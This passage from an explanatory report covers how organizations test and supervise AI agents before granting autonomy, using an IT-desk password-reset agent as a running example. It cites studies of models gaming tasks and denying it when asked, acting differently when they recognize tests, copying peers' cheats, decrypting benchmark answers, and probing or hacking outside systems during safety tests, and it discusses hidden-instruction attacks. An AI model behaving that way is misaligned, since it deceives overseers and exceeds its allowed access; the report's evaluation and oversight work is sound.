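| Improving | 12%, 9%, 6%, 4% | Yes | Yes | Eligible |
| Flawless | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | No | Yes | Not eligible |
| Steady | 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | No | Yes | Not eligible |
| Recently worse | 10%, 2%, 3%, 4% | Yes | Yes | Eligible |

The promotion rule compares an agent's error rate in only the first and last windows of the period, and requires the last to be lower. An agent that never makes mistakes therefore can't advance, because its rate can't fall below zero. The rule also ignores recent decline: an agent whose error rate has doubled since the second window is still eligible if that rate is lower than it was in the first.

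Chance also strongly affects whether an agent meets the condition. Suppose an agent's true correction rate stays at 2% and each window contains 100 outputs. Random variation alone would make the rate in the current window lower than the rate three windows earlier in about 40% of checks. The agent would probably become eligible before long without having improved, so the condition would delay its promotion without adding any evidence.

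There is a case for requiring improvement from the Digital Apprentice, which is supposed to learn a particular professional's methods from corrections, because a falling correction rate is a sign that it does. But an organization that buys a finished agent mostly needs to know whether the agent is good enough, even if it hasn't improved. A better rule for such a buyer would require the correction rate to stay below the ceiling for several windows in a row and would have someone investigate any clear rise.

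The rule also counts every correction equally, so fixing a typo in a message counts as much as stopping a reset of the wrong employee's account. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that the rate also falls when reviewers stop checking carefully.

Weber and Taneja's pilot measured output quality and didn't test any of this. No agent went through a promotion. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts for each condition, with one AI model writing the answers and another grading them. The average grade rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received material on an expert's methods and style. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and a different way of generating answers restored it to 0.957. They present the pilot as an illustration of the mechanisms.

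### Averages and vetoes

An organization with several criteria can combine them in a weighted average. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) combines task success, policy compliance, support from source documents, search quality, cost and speed into a single readiness score, with weights that vary by situation. This works well for choosing between a faster system and a more accurate one when both are acceptable, but badly when one of the criteria is essential.

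Maiorano's self-testing gate, in the other paper, requires a pass on every measure: 80% for task success, 90% for keeping track of a conversation, 95% for safety tests and 80% for citing sources when an answer needs them, with 95% of responses arriving within 15 seconds. The gate rejected two versions in 38 test runs over four weeks. Both had 100% task success, 100% on conversation tracking and 97% on safety, but cited sources in only half the cases that needed them. The plain average of those four percentages is 87%, which looks good despite the missing citations. When Maiorano removed the source criterion from the analysis, both versions passed.

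The ProofAgent Index, which Bousetouane published in July 2026, scores an agent from 0 to 100 on observed behavior (E), the quality of its instructions and other context (Q), compliance (C) and governance (G). With equal weights, the index is the geometric mean, the fourth root of E × Q × C × G, so a low score pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. An agent needs at least 65 for release with restrictions and 85 for full readiness. Certain findings, such as a critical safety failure or missing mandatory compliance evidence, trigger a "hard block" that caps the index at 64.

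Bousetouane tested the index on 12 agents, using three models and two setups across two fields, healthcare and finance. Each agent faced 25 adversarial turns that determined its index, then 10 different turns as an exam. Eight agents failed the exam and four passed, which gives 32 pairs of one failing and one passing agent. The failing agent had the lower index in 31 pairs and tied in the other, for a ranking accuracy (AUC) of 0.98.

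The published scores for the 12 agents undercut much of the argument for the index. Every failing agent scored 52 or less on behavior and every passing agent scored at least 96, so the behavior score alone separates the two groups perfectly, but the paper reports an AUC of only 0.80 for it. The paper also credits the hard-block cap with raising the AUC from 0.97 to 0.98. But all six blocked agents scored below 57 before any cap, so a cap of 64 couldn't have changed their scores. The results don't show that the governance scores or the vetoes improved the predictions. Bousetouane also works for the company that develops the index.

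An average can hide a low behavior score, as happened with two agents built on the weakest model. One scored 52 on behavior but 92 or 93 on everything else, which gave it an index of 80 and a rating of "ready with caveats". The other scored 48 on behavior and got the same rating with an index of 70. Both failed the exam. A minimum behavior score of 60 would have stopped them without affecting any agent that passed. That number is chosen in hindsight, but many reasonable minimums between 52 and 96 would have worked.

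A company with many vetoes will also hold back a lot of good agents, and its staff may start to look for ways around the gate. Suppose an agent meets ten criteria, and each test has an independent 5% chance of failing it by mistake. If one failure blocks release, the agent's chance of getting through is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Zeloni and colleagues handle this by setting, for each criterion, whether a failure blocks release, sends the case to a person or only appears in the report. A few serious failures, including leaked personal data and successful attempts to manipulate the system, always block release, even if someone has set that criterion to report only. The IT desk could similarly block promotion after any reset without an identity check, ask a person to review a rise in repeat tickets, and only record the tone of the agent's messages. An average is still useful for following progress.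 ProofAgent reports show the uncapped score alongside the capped one because a blocked agent's capped score can stay at 64 through several real improvements.

### Who lets software decide

An organization could decide on test results alone, without requiring anyone to sign off. In August 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 self-selected readers and panel members about this practice. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among those whose organizations use autonomous agents, 32% already allowed certain low-risk production changes on automated test results alone, and another 24% were building toward it within a year. The combined share, 56%, was down from 75% in July. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

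A fall of that size in one month is somewhat suspect. The two surveys reached different people, and more of the August group made the final decision on AI purchases (53%, against 44% in July). That difference doesn't explain the whole change, because the figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. But neither group was a random sample, and the survey didn't establish why opinions had changed. The results are better evidence that organizations are divided than that a fifth of them changed their minds over the summer.

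In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose organizations test before deployment said that in the past year at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that reached customers. In the July survey of 157 enterprises, republished in Machine Learning Times' *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), half reported such a case and only one in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation. The failure figures count organizations, so they can't be used to derive a failure rate for agents. A company with one failure among 200 releases counts the same as a company with one among two.

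An agent's work can pass its tests and still be wrong. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recounts an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests, but it had stopped storing data. The test values followed a pattern that real users' data wouldn't, so the program calculated each expected answer instead of looking it up. Also, nobody had written down that the database must store whatever users give it.

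The IT desk could make both mistakes. If its criterion is "the employee can log in after the reset", an agent that resets accounts for impostors would still meet it. If technicians write the test tickets, the agent won't be tested on the vague and misspelled requests that employees send. A person who signs off on the promotion can ask about such omissions, which the tests can't reveal by themselves. That benefit is lost if the person looks only at the same summary of test results that the software would have used.

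Weber and Taneja's rule and the AGO gate both give software more power to refuse a promotion than to approve one. In the Digital Apprentice, an agent with good figures still needs a person's authorization. In the consulting firm's process, people review every case the software declines to promote, and the gate's verdict only supports their decision. The IT desk could use the same arrangement for anything that widens the agent's authority. A failed critical test would stop the promotion, and if every test passed, the promotion would go to the risk owner. Automated approval is probably enough for a minor change that anyone can undo, such as letting the agent look up ticket statuses for one more department.

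### Which criteria get a number

The promotion criteria for password resets might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Kind of criterion | Example for password resets | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Task quality | Technicians find at least 99% of sampled resets correct | A percentage |
| Safety | No reset without a completed identity check | A percentage, or a veto |
| Security | No planted attack gets the agent to reset an account | A percentage, or a veto |
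| Cost | Less than $1 per ticket, including review time | An amount or a spending cap |
| Business value | The typical wait falls from 40 minutes to 10 | A comparison, if a baseline exists |
| Readiness of staff | The technician on call can stop the agent within five minutes | Usually a yes or no |

Task quality and speed are the easiest things to measure, because software can record them in every test. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) found technical measures in 83% of the research papers it reviewed and human-centered ones, such as trust and usability, in 30%. Only 15% had both. Companies may measure different things than researchers do, but the gates above also tend toward technical measures. Maiorano's five criteria, for example, are all properties of the assistant's responses, and none concerns cost, business value or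 the people who use the assistant.

A numeric score can't show that one version of an agent is better than another if the score never varies. In Maiorano's 38 runs, the score for keeping track of a conversation was 100% every time, so it never affected a decision, though it could still catch a future fault.

Pass rates can be misleading for security. A 95% pass rate on simulated attacks means five in 100 succeeded. Ordinary employees would rarely stumble on those five, but an attacker can try all 100 and repeat the ones that work. Any successful attack on password resets should therefore block promotion until someone fixes the cause. Passing every test still wouldn't prove the agent secure, since testers can only include attacks they have thought of.

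The promotion decision should consider cost and value, because a reliable agent can still cost more than it is worth. The Forum recommends weighing gains such as faster work against operating costs, and suggests limits on spending or on the cost of each task. The calculation should include the cost of the people who check the agent's work. If the model costs $0.20 per ticket and a technician on $40 an hour spends three minutes on each approval, the review costs $2, ten times as much as the model. Much of the financial benefit of promoting the agent then comes from dropping the approvals, which gives the deployment owner a strong incentive to judge the evidence sufficient.

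Promotion criteria rarely include a number for staff readiness, although parts of it are easy to measure. The Forum requires the organization to have practiced its escalation procedures under realistic conditions, and supervisors to understand the agent's limits, but it sets no measure for either. A manager can mark staff as trained after a one-hour presentation. The IT desk would learn more by running an unannounced drill and timing how long the on-call technician takes to pause the agent, revoke its access and take over the open tickets.

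## Tests and silent running before the first live action

Before the IT-support agent acts on a real account, the company can try it on old tickets, in a copy of its systems, and on live tickets where its answers have no effect. No employee gets locked out if the agent fails during these tests, so the team can let it fail many times and find out why.

### Test cases from past work

Closed tickets are the obvious source of test cases, since they contain employees' own wording and show what a technician did. The team has to restore each ticket to how it looked when it arrived, because the technician's later notes would give the agent hints that it won't have in live work. The agent may also find the answer in the ticket archive, so the archive in the test should end the day before the ticket arrived.

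A random sample of tickets will contain mostly common problems. If one ticket in 2,000 involves two employees with the same name, a sample of 500 has a 78% chance of containing no such ticket, so the team should deliberately add rare and dangerous cases. The overall pass rate will then no longer reflect the normal mix of work, so the team should report results for each type of ticket.

Each test also needs a definition of success. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that an agent can often give several acceptable answers to the same request, so a test can't just compare its answer with a stored one. Checking what changed in the systems afterwards usually works better. In one of Ritchie and colleagues' customer-support tests, a customer asked for the best graphics card under $900 and mentioned that the name on the account "should be set to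 Sarah Kim". OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, treated this as a request to change the name, but the customer was only identifying the account. A test that checked only the recommended card would have missed the mistake.

The team should run each case several times, but the score depends on how it counts successes. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a ticket has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five of five runs, but is almost certain to succeed in at least one. The chance of at least one success is of little use to an IT desk, because the first attempt already changes the account. Running 100 tickets five times gives 500 results but still covers only 100 problems, so repetition can't make up for a narrow set of cases.

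### Criteria for whole sequences of actions

An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. For example, it might reset a password before checking the employee's identity. If the employee is genuine, the check still succeeds and the final result looks correct.

Huo and colleagues therefore want organizations to test an agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its reasoning, its tool calls and what the systems returned. Their deployment checklist starts with recording trajectories and having experts review a sample for the failures most likely in their own field. The organization then sets acceptance criteria for correctness, safety and compliance. Each criterion should describe either a property of the trajectory or the results of many runs. For password resets, the criteria might look like this (the examples are invented):

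| What the criterion covers | Example |
|---|---|
| Order | The identity check succeeds before the agent calls the reset tool |
| Scope | The agent changes only the account named in the ticket |
| Recovery | After a timeout, the agent checks the account's state before trying again |
| Stopping | After two failed attempts, the agent passes the ticket to a technician |
| Results over many runs | For each type of ticket, at least 95% of cases succeed in all five runs |

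Software can check all of these from the tool calls and the state of the systems, without relying on the agent's own account of what it did, which may be false. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

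The checklist gives an organization no way to judge when it has tested enough. Programmers can measure what share of a program's code their tests run, but Huo and colleagues note that agents have no accepted equivalent. They suggest reporting the pass rate together with the kinds of failure and the situations the tests covered. This would expose some common gaps. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests addressed matters such as security, speed or recovery from faults. The checklist is a proposal, and they report no trial of it.

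### A sealed copy of the systems

Huo and colleagues recommend running complete tasks in a staging environment, a copy that resembles the live systems as closely as possible. Ritchie and colleagues used a simulated shop with linked records of customers, employees, products, orders and support tickets, tools for searching and changing them, and a log of everything the agent reads or writes. For its own version, the IT desk would need fictional employees, accounts and laptops, and a way to restore them after each run so that one run's changes don't affect the next.

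The copy should keep the original's inconsistencies. In another of the shop's tests, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry those cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried other searches. If someone had corrected the spelling while building the copy, the test wouldn't have shown this difference between the models.

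A copy also lets the team cause failures on purpose, such as making the installer time out after the program has installed but before the agent receives confirmation. An agent that tries again without checking may use up a second license.

The copy needs to be cut off from outside systems, including email. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that models hacked into real organizations and websites during safety tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how agents in another company's safety test probed the group's website and impersonated staff in October 2026.

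Testers should attack the agent in this environment too, for instance by hiding an instruction in a ticket's attachment. A fixed list of known attacks is easy to rerun after every change. But Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that such lists create a false sense of security because they don't adapt to the agent's defenses as a human attacker would. In a contest that Zou's company, Gray Swan, reported in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 hidden-instruction attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once.

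In a November 2026 contest on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant. At the 0.3% rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The IT desk's testers therefore need time to try many variations, and they should know which tools the agent has.

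### Silent running, step by step

Silent running uses live cases while keeping the agent's outputs from having any effect. Software engineers call it shadow mode, and hospitals such as Duke Health call it silent evaluation. At the IT desk, it could work like this:

1. A ticket arrives, and the software sends it to a technician and the agent at the same time.
2. The agent looks up what it needs through read-only access. When it calls a tool that would change something or send a message, the software records the call without carrying it out.
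3. The technician resolves the ticket as usual without seeing the agent's proposal, which might otherwise influence the decision.
4. The software pairs the two records and marks the differences.
5. A senior technician judges the differences without knowing which version came from the agent, and also checks a sample of the matches.

The last step is necessary because the technicians make mistakes too. Suppose the agent and the technicians agree on 900 of 1,000 tickets. A simple comparison would give the agent a 10% error rate. The senior technician reviews the other 100 tickets and finds that the agent was wrong on 45, the technicians were wrong on 40, and both solutions were acceptable on 15. In a sample of 90 of the 900 matches, both were wrong on two tickets, which suggests about 20 shared errors in all. The agent's estimated error rate is then 6.5%, against 6% for the technicians. The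 estimate of shared errors is rough, but the team would have missed these errors if it hadn't checked any matches.

Stanford's DEPLOYR system is a well-documented technical example, although it runs prediction models rather than agents. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe connecting 12 models to the hospital's electronic medical records. Each predicted whether one laboratory value, such as sodium or hemoglobin, would be abnormal. When a clinician signed an order for the test, the software collected the patient's current data, ran the model and stored the prediction without showing it to anyone. Another program later paired the prediction with the laboratory result. The trial lasted five weeks and cost less than $300 in cloud computing, not counting the specialists who set it up.

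All 12 models had lower ranking accuracy (AUC, where guessing scores 0.5) on live cases than on past data. The drop ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 and averaged about 0.05. The sodium model, for example, fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Corbin and colleagues suggest three possible causes: patients or practices had changed since the training data was collected, some information in the research database wasn't yet available when the clinician ordered the test, and the two databases didn't match perfectly. They recommend basing the final decision to deploy on results from the silent run where possible.

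An IT desk could run into the same problems, for instance if the company has switched to new laptops or if a field that technicians fill in later is still blank in the live ticket system. But DEPLOYR's model was easier to check, because the hospital performed every blood test anyway and the laboratory result showed whether the model was right, whatever the clinician thought. For many tickets, an IT desk can only compare the agent's output with a technician's judgment.

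### Where silent running stops working for agents

A prediction model gives one answer per case, so silent running can capture everything it does, but an agent's next step depends on the result of its last one. If the agent proposes a password reset and the software doesn't carry it out, nobody learns whether the employee could have logged in afterwards or what the agent would have done if the login had still failed.

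Questions cause the same difficulty. An employee writes "it's not working again", and the agent reasonably proposes to ask which program is affected. The employee never receives the question, so the test of that ticket ends there. Silent running therefore provides the least evidence about vague tickets, where a good agent would ask before acting.

Silent running can't observe the steps after the agent's first change, where even a small error rate per step adds up. Suppose resolving a ticket takes ten steps, the agent makes its first change at step four, and each step has an independent 99% chance of being right. The agent has a 96% chance of getting the first four steps right, but only a 90% chance of getting all ten right. A silent trial would measure something close to 96%.

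The team can get further by having the software return an invented reply, such as "reset successful". The agent can then continue, but the rest of the trial only covers cases where every reset succeeds. Alternatively, the software can show the agent what the technician did at each step and prompt it for the next action. This produces more comparisons, but only along the technician's path. If the agent would have made a mistake at step four, the trial doesn't show how it would handle the consequences. The sandbox can show this because actions take effect there, but its employees and faults are artificial. Silent running and the sandbox are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

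### Why good results may not carry over

A silent trial covers only what happens while it runs. Four weeks at the IT desk would provide 8,000 tickets but might not include a major outage or a large intake of new employees. The team can simulate these events in the sandbox, but only in the forms it thinks of.

Test answers can leak as well. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the realistic setting. NIST found agents that looked up solutions online or consulted newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized the test and decrypted its answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026). A company's own tickets are less likely to be on the web,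 but the agent may be able to reach them in shared folders or old backups.

**Cheating on the task.** An agent may also satisfy the scoring without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the test counts closed tickets, the IT agent could close them without solving them. Gray Swan's tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that developers can't train models on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines rates from Gray Swan with others that Faisal reports, as of early December 2026.

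| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences may mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order also changes with the hazard. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A buyer can reasonably use these figures to choose which models to try, but not to estimate how often an agent with the company's own instructions and tools will cheat.

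The conditions of a test can encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

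Vaid's results complicate the recommendation in Huo and colleagues' checklist to turn lessons from successful and failed runs into instructions or memory for the agent. They don't rule out the practice, because Vaid studied records shared between agents rather than lessons that people had edited. But such lessons should probably describe the correct method and leave out any shortcut that worked. A team should also clear the agent's memory before each test and keep some of the scoring checks hidden.

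Models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Recent evidence suggests that agents can behave either better or worse in tests than in real use. In a small experiment on a single test environment, the forum user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared tests in which agents meet a warning or restriction during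 a long task with similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests.

Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it a purpose for the test changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect purposes having opposite effects. This might explain part of peralice's result, since the added line hinted at the purpose by mentioning behavior, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

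Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Another forum user, cheema (2026), objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little about how those choices changed. This matters because one of the studies cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

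An adopting organization can't look inside a vendor's model, but it can compare the agent's behavior in different settings. Suppose the agent proposes an identity check before 99% of resets in the sandbox but only 94% in silent running. Differences in the tickets might explain this, so the team should run some of the same tickets through both. Silent running is harder for the agent to recognize as a test because the tickets are real, although a tool that always replies "recorded, not executed" would reveal it.

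### Promotions that this evidence can support

Good results from all these methods can justify starting a pilot in which a technician approves every action. They can also justify letting the agent look up information without approval, if its account is read-only and it can see only what its users are allowed to see. An agent that only advises needs little more testing, since silent running captures all its output. But these methods do not show how staff will respond to the advice, including whether they will notice when it is wrong.

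The same evidence might be enough for a few trivial changes, such as adding a category label to a ticket. The sandbox can show the whole sequence, software can check the result, and anyone can undo the change.

Sandbox tests and silent running aren't enough to justify letting the agent reset passwords without approval. In silent running the agent only proposes resets, and the sandbox has no real employees who misunderstand a message or real impostors who keep trying. In VentureBeat's August survey, most organizations that test before deployment had seen something pass its tests and then fail in front of customers. The IT desk therefore needs a period in which the agent resets passwords on real accounts but a technician can stop each reset before it takes effect.

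## Supervised work and what human approvals prove

In the IT desk's pilot, a technician approves each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. Suppose that after ten weeks the agent has proposed 1,000 actions, and the technicians have approved 980 and corrected or rejected 20. The team will probably cite this 98% approval rate as its case for promoting the agent. The agent may well be right 98% of the time, but the approval rate would be the same if it were wrong 10% of the time and the technicians noticed a fifth of its mistakes.

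The correction rate here is 2%. If every correction fixes a real mistake, this rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer notices. A pilot normally records only the correction rate, so nobody can tell whether a low rate means that the agent makes few errors or that the reviewer misses many.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People who supervise a usually reliable machine tend to check it less, which psychologists call automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. A technician who approves resets between phone calls has the same competing demands on their attention.

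People also tend to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched pictures somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many of these people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. In their study, 20 young adults looked for a tool among everyday objects. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people who couldn't change their answers missed 31% of the tools, while those who could reverse their previous answer missed 10%. This doesn't explain all such misses, because Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that the effect remained in harder searches even when people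 could correct or confirm their answers. An approval tool could reduce slips of the hand by waiting 30 seconds before it carries out an action and showing a cancel button, but this wouldn't help a technician who never saw the problem.

People may miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

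These percentages come from searching pictures, so they don't carry over directly to reviewing proposed password resets. If the same tendency applies, though, a reviewer's catch rate will fall as the agent improves. Suppose an agent's error rate drops from 10% to 1%, and the technicians' catch rate drops from 80% to 50% because they see fewer mistakes. The correction rate then falls from 8% to 0.5%, a sixteenfold drop, so the pilot's figures overstate the agent's tenfold improvement.

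### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide the best recent data on approvals, because many of them ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Most individual commands are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate could be about right.

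To find out whether people were checking the commands they approved, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

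An IT technician might do better, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline over a session may also partly reflect a change in who was answering, because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic was also making the case for a product feature, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But even with a catch rate several times higher, people would approve most of the dangerous commands.

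People who frequently approve an agent's actions may still be paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. Someone reading an approval log can't tell which of these explanations applies.

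Some approvals involve no decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the system had approved the action automatically, often because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The IT desk should therefore exclude approvals that came from a standing permission or an "approve all" button from its count.

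Even a careful reviewer can approve a bad action if the approval request leaves out the relevant fact. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report, then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

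Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
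| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the overall trend is clearer. Half the requests were unsafe, so the mistakes can't be explained by unsafe requests being rare. At 500 approvals a week, moving from the first kind of prompt to the last would add a little over two hours to the IT desk's weekly work, which seems reasonable when the approvals control access to employees' accounts.

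### Estimating the true error rate

An organization can measure the catch rate by planting errors. The software occasionally shows the reviewer a proposal that the team knows to be wrong, and records whether the reviewer stops it. The estimate is then:

error rate = correction rate ÷ catch rate

If technicians correct 2% of the agent's outputs and catch 60% of the planted errors, the estimated error rate is 0.02 / 0.6, or about 3.3%. In 1,000 outputs, that is about 33 mistakes, of which the technicians caught 20 and approved about 13. If they had caught a smaller share of the planted errors, the same 2% correction rate would imply a higher error rate.

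| Catch rate | Estimated error rate | Errors approved per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 2.2% | 2 |
| 60% | 3.3% | 13 |
| 30% | 6.7% | 47 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 14.7% | 127 |

The calculation assumes, above all, that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. A proposal to reset the chief executive's password for no reason is much easier to notice than one that confuses two employees with similar names. If technicians catch 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the true error rate is 6.7%, twice the estimate. The team can make its planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes the agent made in the sandbox or during silent running. But somebody noticed those mistakes, so the subtlest kinds will probably still be missing and the estimate will tend to be too low.

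The calculation is also valid only if the corrections were justified. Technicians sometimes rewrite a message because they prefer their own wording. If five of the 20 corrections were matters of taste, the agent made 15 / 0.6 = 25 mistakes, and its error rate was 2.5%. A second person should therefore sort the corrections into real mistakes and preferences before anyone calculates the error rate. The 2% must also exclude the planted errors, because the team made them.

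A single catch rate can also hide differences between types of error. Technicians may notice nearly every misspelled name but few excessive permissions, so the team should calculate a separate rate for each type when it has enough cases.

A small sample makes the result uncertain. If technicians catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 72%. The agent's error rate could then be anywhere from 2.8% to 4.3%, even if the 2% were exact. That range includes 3%, so the team couldn't tell whether the agent meets a promotion gate with a 3% limit. At five planted errors a week in a pilot of 100 tickets, collecting the 50 would take ten weeks.

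### What helps reviewers catch more

**Planted errors.** Planted errors may improve attention as well as measure it. Many countries require airport security to insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary pictures, with feedback after each planted T, made the students better at finding the other Ts without increasing false alarms.

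In the second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. An IT desk that plants only wrong-account resets should therefore not expect its technicians to notice more unsafe installations. It needs to plant every kind of error it worries about.

Other results are less favorable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. Using simplified pictures in the style of breast scans, Chen and Howe compared planting targets with having two people examine every image. Planting increased both correct detections and false alarms, but didn't convincingly improve people's ability to tell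 targets from non-targets. More false alarms may be acceptable at an IT desk, where a wrongly rejected reset delays an employee by a few minutes, but they would also inflate the correction rate.

Weber and Taneja recommend periodic planted checks for their Digital Apprentice. The checks should continue even after the catch rate looks good, because technicians may become less attentive once they stop expecting planted errors. The software has to cancel every planted action, even if a technician approves it. Telling technicians about the checks in advance is fairer. Chen and Howe told radiologists in advance because they thought a clinic couldn't deceive them.

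In a second blind review, another technician can check a random sample of the agent's original proposals without knowing what the first one decided. This measures the catch rate on real errors, so nobody has to invent realistic ones. If the second technician finds 12 mistakes and the first had caught 6 of them, the first technician's catch rate is about 50%.

This works only if the two people's misses are independent, and they may not be. Chen and Howe cite earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues showing that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. When both reviewers miss the same hard errors, the catch rate looks better than it is. According to Becker and colleagues, the evidence on whether double review reduces misses is mixed. A second reviewer would probably find more errors by working differently, for example by checking the account's records instead of reading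 the agent's summary, than by repeating the same check.

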